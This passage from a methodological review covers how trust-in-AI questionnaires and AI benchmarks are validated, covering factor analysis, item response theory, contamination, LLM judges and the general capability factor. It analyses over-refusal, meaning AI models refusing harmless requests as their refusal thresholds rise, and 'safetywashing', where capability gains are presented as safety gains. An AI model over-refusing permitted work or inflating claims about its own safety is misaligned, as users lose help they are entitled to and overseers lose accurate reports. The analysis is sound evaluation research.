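From one chatbot to the other, trust fell by 2.57 points and distrust rose by 2.50. From one car to the other, trust fell by 2.04 points and distrust rose by 2.05. Whenever a video raised one score, it lowered the other by about the same amount.

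These large gaps also inflate the correlation between the scores. The published averages and standard deviations imply that trust and distrust correlated at only about −0.46 among viewers of the same video. The example with rating habits predicts nearly the same value, so the weaker correlation does not favour two attitudes over one. Differences between the videos account for about 45 per cent of the variance in each score. Removing them from the example leaves 35 of the attitude's 80 points, and the correlation becomes (−0.35 + 0.10)/0.55, or −0.45.

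A third possibility is that the factors reflect what the statements are about. Most of the positive statements concern how well the system works, while most of the negative ones concern deceit and harm. A person might think a system is competent but dishonest, and this distinction between competence and honesty would then look like one between trust and distrust. Researchers could separate wording from subject by writing both positive and negative statements on each subject.

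| Subject | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The AI is reliable | The AI is unreliable |
| Honesty | The AI is honest | The AI is deceptive |

If answers grouped by column, wording would be the likely cause. If they grouped by row, people would be judging performance and honesty separately.

To test whether distrust is a separate attitude from trust, researchers need a system that gives people reasons for both. Scharowski and colleagues describe a chatbot that writes good poetry but can't supply accurate scientific references. An experienced user should score high on both trust and distrust if the two are separate, and near the middle on both if they are opposites.

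Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that mixing positively and negatively worded items has distorted the factors found in questionnaires about usability and website design. They still distinguish trust from distrust because the distinction has a theoretical basis. That is a good reason to look for two attitudes, but the Jian scale is badly suited to finding them because it confounds distrust with negative wording.

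### A score from twelve items or from three

McGrath and colleagues, a team led by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested the same scale in the United States with written stories instead of videos. In each of two studies, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans, or a third system, which was a medical diagnosis app in one study and a flight booking app in the other. One study varied how well the system had performed. The other varied its integrity; for example, the phone assistant had either recommended the best plan or listed sponsored plans first without saying so.

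The average score on all twelve items was 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better system in all six comparisons. It correlated weakly with people's general tendency to trust other people (0.02 to 0.26) and a little more with their tendency to trust machines (0.13 to 0.37). This suggests that the score mostly reflects what people think of the particular system.

An exploratory factor analysis again produced two factors, with "I am wary of the system" loading on both. McGrath and colleagues then used new answers to compare two versions of the two-factor model that differed only in the placement of the wariness item. The better version had a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09, much like Scharowski and colleagues' result. McGrath and colleagues did not fit a one-factor model for comparison, and they say they can't rule out an effect of the reversed items. They still keep a single score,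 partly because its alpha was 0.94, but a high alpha can't show that the items measure one thing.

The two teams found similar factors but gave opposite advice. A single score loses little information for stories and videos like these, where distrust falls as trust rises. It loses more when some respondents have no opinion of the system or mixed experience of it. Reporting the two scores separately is safer, since readers can combine them.

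McGrath and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendations. The trust score and the other predictors together explained at least 70 per cent of the variance in these intentions. McGrath and colleagues present this as predictive validity, but by Mayer and colleagues' definition, being willing to follow advice that could turn out badly is very close to trust itself. The result is better read as agreement between two measures of similar attitudes, taken a few minutes apart. Nobody in the studies had to act on a recommendation, and McGrath and colleagues note that people don't always do what they intend.

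McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version for researchers who need to measure trust repeatedly during a task, when twelve items are too many. They compared how strongly each item correlated with the total score and with people's intentions, and how removing it changed alpha and the average correlation between items. They kept the items about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. These items also had three of the four highest loadings in Scharowski and colleagues' data, between 0.95 and 0.96, so the core of the scale was the same in both studies. The item about familiarity was the weakest in both.

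McGrath and colleagues' short version of the questionnaire has an alpha of 0.97, but no item about integrity, deceit or harm. They infer that performance matters most in people's trust in AI. That inference is weak because they chose items partly by how well the items predicted willingness to follow recommendations, which may depend more on competence than other forms of trust do.

They then tested the short version on new participants, who read about an honest or a dishonest phone assistant. The average score was 5.30 for the honest assistant and 2.92 for the dishonest one, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for the full scale. So scores on the short version seem to reflect integrity, even though none of its items are about integrity. But in the story, the dishonest assistant's sponsored plan was also more expensive than the customer needed. Participants may have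 rated the assistant as unreliable because it gave bad advice rather than because it was dishonest. A stricter test would use an assistant that secretly takes payments from phone companies but still recommends the best plan.

### Two scales for language models

De Duro and colleagues' Trust-In-LLMs Index is a six-item scale with one factor for closeness to language models and one for reliance on them. Before surveying people, they tested the eight draft items on GPT-4, a step they call "LLM-simulated validity". They prompted the model 160 times to answer as an American of a given age, sex, education and income, and took five sets of answers each time, 800 in all. The simulated answers formed two or three factors, depending on the method, with alphas above 0.85.

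The prompts also told GPT-4 how much each imaginary person trusted language models. One was a 22-year-old woman who did not trust them at all. An instruction like this will lower her answers to most of the items, so the prompts themselves would make the items correlate. The simulation can show how GPT-4 interprets the items' wording, but it is not evidence that real people's answers have a common cause.

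One item, "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine," is faulty. GPT-4's answers to it followed a different pattern from people's. De Duro and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the opening clause and GPT-4 to the whole sentence. They kept the item and counted agreement with it as trust, although a user who always keeps the last word is limiting how far she relies on the model. Among the 521 people who had used language models, this item had the highest average of the eight items, at 3.05 out of 5.

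De Duro and colleagues compared the index with personality, cognitive flexibility and signs of emotional distress, but not with an existing trust scale or people's behavior. Its factors had correlations of 0.10 to 0.16 with openness and extraversion. Cognitive flexibility correlated with reliance at 0.07 and had no significant correlation with closeness. De Duro and colleagues take this as support for separating reliance from closeness, but a correlation of 0.07 is weak evidence for that.

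They also report that users averaged 14.55 on a scale from 6 to 30, while people who had never used a language model averaged 7.42. But non-users could hardly have scored much higher, because two of the six items concern how much time people spend improving their prompts and whether they would feel dismay if their interactions with the model stopped.

*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents PT-LLM-8, an eight-item scale of perceived trustworthiness. The scale is based on TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models on qualities such as truthfulness and privacy. It covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. In a survey, 752 users in the United Kingdom rated the model they mainly used. Their answers formed one factor with an alpha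 of 0.90. The scale also passed tests of measurement invariance between men and women.

Eight items with an alpha of 0.90 correlate with each other at about 0.53 on average, so users who consider a model truthful also tend to think it protects their privacy and obeys the law. Most users can't check the last two, so they may be extending a general impression of the product to qualities they haven't observed. A single factor in users' judgements therefore doesn't show that the eight qualities occur together in the models, and a model that answers truthfully could still leak personal data.

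Dropping items also affects the two scales differently. De Duro and colleagues removed their only direct question about hallucinations because it loaded on both factors. In PT-LLM-8 each item stands for one quality, so dropping the privacy item because of a low loading would leave privacy out of the score.

### Overlapping scales

McGrath and colleagues cite a review that found 30 separate questionnaires about trust in technology. Some have different names but nearly the same content. Yankouskaya and colleagues commit this jangle fallacy when they list TIAS and TPA as two related scales, since both names refer to the same twelve statements of the Jian scale.

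Overlap between two questionnaires is harder to detect when their statements differ. Scharowski and colleagues took a correlation of 0.85 between the Jian trust score and their second trust questionnaire as a sign that the two measure different things. But if the second questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for random error would raise the correlation to 0.92.

Other scales labelled "trust" differ in content. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes two. One has 19 items in five groups: reliability and competence, familiarity, understanding, the developers' intentions, and trust itself. Researchers can use the total as a measure of overall trust, so people may gain points for knowing a system well, even if experience has taught them not to rely on it. The other, designed for robots, has respondents estimate what percentage of the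 time a robot will meet certain criteria, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust.

The table compares the scales for AI by what their items cover.

| Scale | Items | Factors | Alpha | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | 2 | 0.94 for one total score | Performance, deceit and harm, confidence, wariness |
| Short Jian scale | 3 | Not tested | 0.97 | Confidence, reliability, trust |
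| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 6 | 2 | 0.89 and 0.78 | Attachment, effort, reliance at work |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 | Judgements of eight qualities |

The same event could change scores on one scale but not another. A warmer chatbot might raise closeness scores on the Trust-In-LLMs Index without changing scores on the short Jian scale. A privacy scandal might lower PT-LLM-8 scores even if people still called the chatbot reliable. These differences wouldn't mean that one of the scales had failed, but a headline about a rise or fall in "trust in AI" would hide them.

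### Claims about users and claims about systems

The evidence for the Jian scale is good enough to support some claims about users' attitudes. Its trust score responds strongly to how a system behaves and measures more than the inverse of perceived risk. Viewers gave fairly similar risk ratings to the safe car (39 out of 100) and the chatbot with false answers (46), but trust scores of 4.10 and 2.00. A researcher could reasonably use the scale to test whether explaining a system's errors changes people's confidence in it.

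Comparisons between products need more care. The people who rated models with PT-LLM-8 had presumably chosen those models partly because they liked them. If one company's users gave higher ratings than another's, the reason might be that the companies attracted different people. The two groups could also interpret the statements differently, and invariance between men and women doesn't rule that out.

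None of these scores measures how trustworthy a system is. PT-LLM-8 could help researchers find out whether better privacy protection changes what users believe, but only if they measure the protection separately. For example, viewers of Scharowski and colleagues' videos gave an average distrust score of 4.95 to the car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. That was a sensible response to what they saw, but the scene was staged and nobody was in danger, so the score records their reaction to a video and isn't evidence of how often any real car fails to stop.

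## What changes when the test-takers are AI models?

To measure a property of an AI system itself, researchers have to test the system. AI models replace the people who fill in a questionnaire, and prompts or whole benchmarks replace the items. The results still form a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, so the same software will produce loadings, factors and fit indices. But those figures depend on assumptions about the test-takers, and AI models break several of those assumptions.

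It can be unclear what counts as the test-taker. A model that carries out tasks on websites works inside a scaffold, the software that manages its searches, tools and recovery from errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on measuring AI, counts the model and scaffold together as one test-taker because the scaffold substantially affects the result. A company that puts the same model in a different scaffold may therefore get a different score.

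A test designed for people can measure something different in a model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts a memory test in which people open boxes to find hidden tokens and have to remember which boxes they have tried. Language models keep no memory between turns, so the prompt lists all the earlier moves. The test therefore measures how well a model uses a record rather than whether it can remember. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without such a record and 0.98 with one.

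### Difficulty and discrimination

Most benchmark items have two outcomes, pass and fail. Item response theory (IRT) predicts each outcome from the test-taker's latent level and the properties of the item. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a pass is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's level, usually on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a test-taker has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises around b, and corresponds to a loading in factor analysis.

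| Item | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1, a = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 1) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Sharply discriminating (b = 0, a = 3) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A plain average ignores these differences. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends IRT partly because it allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Suppose one model passes 60 per cent of items with difficulty 1, and another passes 80 per cent of items with difficulty −1. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the first model's level is about 1.4 and the second's about 0.4, so the first is stronger despite its lower percentage. But the difficulties of both tests must be on a common scale, which usually requires some models to take both.

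IRT can also reveal faulty items. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. The *Conclusion* chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook reports that up to 84 per cent of the items researchers flagged for unusual statistics had errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording.

### Thirty models that count as ten

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that test-takers are independent. But developers often release several versions of one model, and other companies train their own versions of it. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the safety benchmark results of 81 models, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They note that models from one developer share training methods and aren't independent.

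Suppose a safety benchmark correlates at 0.40 with general capability across 30 models. The standard way to get a 95 per cent interval is to convert the correlation to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which is 0.42 here, and to add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3). With 30 independent models, the limits are 0.05 and 0.80, which convert back to correlations of 0.05 and 0.66. The true correlation is therefore probably positive.

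Suppose that the 30 models are really ten base models, each in three versions with nearly identical scores. They carry about as much information as ten models, and the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.82, so the data are compatible with a moderate negative correlation as well as a very strong positive one. If the versions differ somewhat, the effective number of models lies between 10 and 30, but the table of scores doesn't show what it is.

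Researchers can remove near-duplicates, but that requires judgement. In a 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591, partly by grouping similar models automatically and partly by applying subjective criteria.

*Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (Botter, 2026) lists eight open problems for this kind of work. Stewart and colleagues cite three of them to explain why they chose simple methods. One is whether a more detailed IRT model, with several score levels per item, can recover the right values when the AI models tested are few and related. Good predictions wouldn't show that it can. Another is how to compare developers, since no one has established that groups of 21 and 11 models are enough to estimate an item's properties separately for each developer. Stewart and colleagues add that their simpler methods have these problems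 too.

### More items than models

Psychologists usually give a few dozen items to hundreds of people, while AI researchers often have hundreds of items and only a few dozen test-takers or fewer. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists results for 14 test-takers on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a test of using websites, and for 38 models on the 800 tasks of CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code.

Having many items helps to estimate one model's score. If a model passes half of WebArena's 812 tasks, the standard error of its score is only about 1.8 percentage points, provided the tasks are independent. But more items don't help to estimate how the items relate to each other, because each correlation between two items still comes from 14 test-takers. Even if all the tasks were unrelated, about 16,000 of the 329,266 pairs of tasks would have correlations significant at the 5 per cent level.

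A factor analysis of such a table would be almost meaningless. With 14 test-takers, at most 13 eigenvalues can be above zero, and they add up to 812, so they average about 62. An analyst who used the Kaiser criterion on pure noise would keep all 13 factors. Parallel analysis would avoid that mistake, but 14 test-takers would still provide too little information.

Stewart and colleagues analysed 32,238 answers from 81 AI models to 398 items. Fitting a two-parameter model with a single latent level means estimating 877 quantities, two for each item and one for each AI model. The estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination depend mainly on 81 passes and fails, many of them from related AI models. One remedy is to combine items into a few subtests before the factor analysis, but then the analyst has to decide in advance which items belong together.

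### Saturated tests, leaked answers and unreliable judges

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly full marks. In the two-parameter model, the information an item gives about a test-taker's level is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 0.5. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, P(1 − P) is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, so about five such items give as much information as one item with the same a and a P of 0.5.

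Stewart and colleagues took their data from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. The models' average pass rates were 92 to 94 per cent on three of the four datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests. The fourth, HarmBench, averaged 67 per cent and was the only one with enough variation to analyse. Tests with pass rates this high may still separate weaker models, but if scores are averaged over all four datasets, most of the differences between models come from HarmBench, whatever the nominal weights. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report in *Lost in Benchmarks* that top models are also hard to tell apart on general benchmarks.

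Saturation also weakens correlations. If all the best models score between 93 and 95 on a test, most of the differences between them are due to chance, so their scores will hardly correlate with anything else. An analyst might then mistake a test that has become too easy for one that measures a separate ability.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. A contaminated item is easier for that model than for an equally able model that never saw it, which is a form of differential item functioning. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that contamination raises scores but rarely changes rankings. This is reassuring for people who only want to know which model is best, but less so for a regulator who requires a score of 90, because an inflated score can pass the threshold without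 any change in rank.

Another language model, acting as a judge, often scores open-ended answers. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe answers and wrongly passes 20 per cent of unsafe ones. A model that answers safely 95 per cent of the time then scores 86.5, and one that answers safely 85 per cent of the time scores 79.5. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the judge makes different errors for different models, for example by favouring answers in a style like its own.

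*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines LLM judges for faults that researchers have long studied in people who mark essays, including severity, the halo effect (letting one quality influence the marks for others) and changes between versions of the judge. The halo effect is especially troublesome for factor analysis. If a judge gives fluent answers high marks for accuracy, harmlessness and helpfulness, the three scores will correlate even if the qualities don't.

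Researchers can include the judge's severity, s, in an IRT model by replacing θ − b with θ − b − s. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that earlier applications of IRT to AI benchmarks covered only items with a right or wrong answer, where no judge is involved. Estimating severity requires several judges to score overlapping sets of answers, and it doesn't remove an error that all the judges share.

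### A population that changes with every release

Human populations change slowly enough for a scale's norms to remain useful for years, but developers replace their AI models within months and usually release only those that did well in internal tests. Whenever the sample of models changes, a model's score relative to the average changes too, and the factors themselves can change.

Pooling old and new models can by itself create a strong correlation between benchmarks. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each generation of models, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, and the next generation scores 20 points higher on both. If an analyst combines equal numbers of old and new models, the difference between generations adds 100 to each benchmark's variance of 25 and raises their covariance from 0 to 100. The correlation is then 100/125, or 0.80, and the analyst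 would find a strong common factor that reflects only when the models were released.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes test items by the demands they make and estimates a separate profile for each model, so its results depend less on which models are in the sample. Psychologists rarely estimate a person's abilities from her answers alone, because collecting enough answers from one person is expensive and other people's data are available. A model can answer thousands of questions, so researchers can estimate its profile from its own answers, and the profile needn't change when a competitor releases a better model. The profile still depends on whether the demands are described correctly.

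### The general capability factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The dominant factor that captures this pattern is called the general capability factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early studies of it.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 AI models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The researchers attributed the poor fit (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26) to the small sample. Ilić and Gignac expected their 591 AI models to show separate abilities like those in theories of human intelligence, but no factor model of that kind fitted acceptably. They settled on a general factor behind every test and a smaller factor for reading, writing and subject knowledge. The general factor accounted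 for 65.6 per cent of the variance. They interpreted it as general achievement, closer to acquired knowledge than to an ability to solve new problems.

More recent work again finds a dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues report one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. He points out that models are not random draws from a population, because developers design each one to improve on the last and train them on overlapping internet data. Both practices would raise the correlations between benchmarks even without a single underlying ability. Thomson argued that human test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping elements, and his explanation fits models at least as well.

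Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers have begun to train models for reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among the eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among the four released from September 2024. With only four models, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would explain about 60 per cent on average, so the later figure is almost no evidence either way about whether a general factor remained. Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

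Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. This result conflicts with a general factor less than it seems to, because they chose the number of factors partly by the Kaiser criterion, which often keeps too many. Their method also keeps the factors uncorrelated, which spreads the variance a general factor would explain across the eight. They used one language model to score all 19 tasks that required written answers, so biases in its scoring may have made some of those scores correlate.

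Even a strong general factor covers only the kinds of test used to derive it. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models did better on text than on images. In one version of the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the prompt also gave the same information in words. A high score on a factor derived mostly from text tests would not have predicted that weakness.

### Separating capability from size

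Larger AI models trained with more computing power tend to score higher, in a fairly regular pattern called a scaling law. Kearns suspects that the general capability factor is largely a proxy for size. He finds a fault in each of two ways of estimating capabilities. Latent factor models allow for measurement error but ignore size. Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead treat the principal components of benchmark scores as capabilities and relate them to the computing power used in training. Their method includes size but has no error term, so a quirk such as an odd answer format becomes part of an AI model's estimated capability.

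His own version, the structured capabilities model, combines the two:

capability = w × log(size) + r

adjusted score = λ × capability + ε

Size is the number of parameters, the values that a developer adjusts in training. The term r is whatever makes a model better or worse than others of its size, and ε is error plus anything specific to one test. If there are several capabilities, each has its own w and loadings.

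The adjustment allows for guessing and for the limit at 100 per cent. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives a score of about 0.25. Kearns essentially replaces a score B with the logarithm of (B − 0.25)/(1 − B). A rise from 0.625 to 0.725 then counts as 0.55, while a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 counts as 1.25, because the last few points are harder to gain.

Adding size can change the picture a great deal. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.80 with the logarithm of size. Size alone would make them correlate at 0.64. If they actually correlate at 0.70, the correlation among models of the same size is only

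(0.70 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.17

An ordinary factor analysis would show a strong common factor here, although the tests have little in common apart from size.

Kearns fitted the statistical models to the scores of 4,395 open AI models on 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles. His model did better than ordinary factor analysis on fit indices that penalise complexity, and no dominant factor remained. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the principal-components approach. He therefore showed that the analysis should account for the AI models' size, and that allowing for measurement error improves prediction.

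If size makes a model better at many things, general capability is still real, and size is one of its causes. Parameter counts explained only 25 per cent of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, so the factor can't be merely a measure of parameter count. Training data and methods also affect capability.

Dependence is also a problem in Kearns's sample. The leaderboard's models had only 64 distinct architectures, and he kept every model with complete results, so conventional methods would understate the uncertainty. His statistical model is also hard to apply to many commercial systems, because developers don't disclose how large the systems are.

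### When capability passes for safety

A developer who trains a more capable model may see its score rise on a safety benchmark and announce that the model is safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues proposed a check on such claims. They used the first principal component of many models' scores on capability benchmarks to give each model a capability score, then correlated that score with the models' results on each safety benchmark. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. These results are for models and benchmarks from 2024, and the analysis would need repeating for current ones.

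The general factor can also make separate safety tests look like measures of one thing. If a test of truthfulness and a test of moral judgement each correlate at 0.80 with capability and share nothing else, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other. An analyst who includes only safety tests will find a common factor and may name it safety, because without a capability test the analyst can't see that the factor reflects capability.

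A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more about drug interactions will give less dangerous medical advice, and that is a real improvement in safety. But the correlation undermines the claim that the developer's safety work produced the improvement. A low correlation is only weak evidence that a benchmark is valid, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation of about zero. A correlation of, for example, 0.40 across 30 related models may also be too uncertain to count as either high or low.

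Comparing versions of one model gives clearer evidence. A developer could take two copies of the same base model, give only one safety training, and test both for capability and safety. If the trained copy scored higher on safety but the same on capability, greater capability couldn't explain the difference.

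## Do AI safety benchmarks measure one thing called safety?

Leaderboards often average several safety benchmarks into one score. Anyone who reads that score as an AI model's level of safety assumes the benchmarks reflect a single attribute. Three studies published between August and October 2026 tested versions of this assumption with methods that psychologists developed for questionnaires, and none supported it.

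### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 AI models to the 5,255 items of eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Health-ORSC concerns requests about health, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

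They used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each model's level on each benchmark separately, then factor-analysed the correlations among the eight sets of levels. This second step included only the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA of 0.32 (good fit is 0.06 or less) |
| Two | 69% | CFI of 0.88 (good fit is 0.95 or more) |
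| Three | 77% | CFI of 0.97 |

A one-factor model clearly fails, but the evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. No solution achieved a good RMSEA. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors, while the version based on principal components kept two. A three-factor model of eight benchmarks also has only seven degrees of freedom, so a high CFI is not hard to get. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the items directly, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fitting. A third helped about half as much, and a fourth only a little. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use three to describe the results.

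| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching strings of text |

Refusal strictness, or how readily a model refuses requests, is almost uncorrelated with the truthfulness factor (0.01) but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

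The names of the other two factors are doubtful. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd description of what it shares with TruthfulQA. AdvBench also tests refusal and isn't especially contextual. Each of these two factors is based on only two benchmarks, and the three factors correspond to the three kinds of scoring. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases will miss a refusal in unusual words, so AdvBench and Health-ORSC may correlate partly because of how models phrase their answers. The analysis also included no capability benchmarks, so it can't show whether the truthfulness factor is partly general knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs".

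The sample has the usual problem of related models, with 36 of the 192 coming from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the number of factors is less certain. This relatedness is less likely to explain why a single factor fits so badly, because the main reason is a large negative correlation between two kinds of benchmark.

### Refusal and over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. AI models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to over-refuse more. To see why, suppose that every model rates how dangerous each request is and refuses those rated above some threshold. Ratings average 0 for harmless requests that look harmful and 1.5 for harmful ones, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A strict model has a threshold of 0 and a lenient one has a threshold of 1. A third, more discerning model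 also has a threshold of 1, but its ratings of harmful requests average 2.5.

| AI model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 93% | 50% |
| Lenient | 69% | 84% |
| Discerning | 93% | 84% |

Moving the refusal threshold improves one score and worsens the other, whereas better discernment can improve both. Refusal and over-refusal scores will therefore correlate negatively if AI models differ mainly in their thresholds, and positively if they differ mainly in discernment. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so these models seem to differ more in their thresholds than in discernment.

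This makes an average depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. With one benchmark of each kind, the lenient model averages 76.6 and the strict one 71.7. Adding a second benchmark of harmful requests with the same results to a leaderboard raises the strict model's average to 78.9 and lowers the lenient model's to 74.1. The order reverses, although nobody has decided that refusing harmful requests matters twice as much as answering harmless ones.

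The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is

(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67)/3 = −0.18

The mean of the three standardised scores correlates at 0.81 and 0.89 with the two refusal benchmarks and at −0.32 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models with a higher mean therefore tend to be worse at answering harmless requests, even though the mean includes a score for answering them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing a harmless request counted in a model's favour. The average correlation rose to 0.78. A test of 25 items chosen for each model also reproduced the full ranking better, with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.79. Cronbach's alpha, calculated from the same three correlations, would go from −0.87 to 0.91. The reversed composite measures strictness consistently, but a model that refused everything would get the highest possible score,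 so the composite would be a poor measure of safety for anyone who also wants harmless questions answered.

The trade-off appears in other data too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks across 53 AI models. The correlation was −0.51 among models from before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. It may have weakened because newer models differ more in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but each group contained only 26 or 27 models, so chance could also explain the change.

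### Different behaviours within HarmBench

A single benchmark might measure one attribute even if a collection of benchmarks doesn't. Stewart and colleagues tested this for HarmBench, which is part of HELM Safety. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks to cover six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Its leaderboard reports the mean of the benchmark scores. The other three tests of refusal in HELM Safety are saturated, so HarmBench provides most of the information about how current models differ in refusing harmful requests.

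Of the 398 usable HarmBench items, 199 are direct harmful requests, which HarmBench calls standard, and 99 are contextual requests, which are placed in a longer scenario. The other 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models scored each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the 81 AI models' answers, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted whether the set-aside answers passed. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result, so a lower score is better. Since 67 per cent of answers passed, predicting a pass with a probability of 0.67 every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

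| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One dimension, one-parameter (items discriminate equally) | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 0.322 |
| Three dimensions: standard, contextual and copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven dimensions: HarmBench's subject categories | 0.255 |

The software probably failed to find good estimates for the two-parameter model, which had the result of 0.470. That model includes the one-parameter model as a special case, so it should fit the answers used for estimation at least as well, but it fitted them much worse. It is therefore fairer to compare the three-dimensional model with the best one-dimensional model, at 0.322. The three-dimensional model still predicted better in all five random divisions of the data, and raised the typical probability given to the correct outcome from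 about 72 to 77 per cent.

Three dimensions predict somewhat better than one. The best one-dimensional model achieves about five-sixths of the reduction in log-loss that three dimensions achieve over the constant prediction, though some of that reduction comes from knowing which items are hard. Seven dimensions predict almost no better than three, so the results don't establish how many dimensions there are.

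The standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, which means that they share about 62 per cent of their variance. If both are normally distributed, the chance that two randomly chosen AI models come in opposite orders on the two factors is

arccos(0.785)/180° ≈ 0.21

If a company chose between two models by how well they refuse direct requests, it would choose the one that is worse at refusing disguised requests about a fifth of the time. This would happen more often if the two models had similar scores, as leading models often do. For a rough ranking, though, combining the two factors loses little information, since about 88 per cent of the variance in their mean comes from what they share.

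The copyright factor correlates with the other two at only 0.45 and 0.60, because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training. A model that was not trained on a song's lyrics may pass the item without any tendency to refuse. Stewart and colleagues consider this the clearest example of one score mixing two causes.

They then removed the copyright items to see whether the rest measured one attribute. The two-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for the one-dimensional model, and it again did better in every division of the data. But it raised the typical probability given to the correct outcome by only about one percentage point. The one-dimensional model was also the two-parameter type that had behaved strangely before, so part of the difference may again come from poor estimation. The evidence that copyright items differ from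 the others is much stronger than the evidence that standard and contextual requests measure separate attributes.

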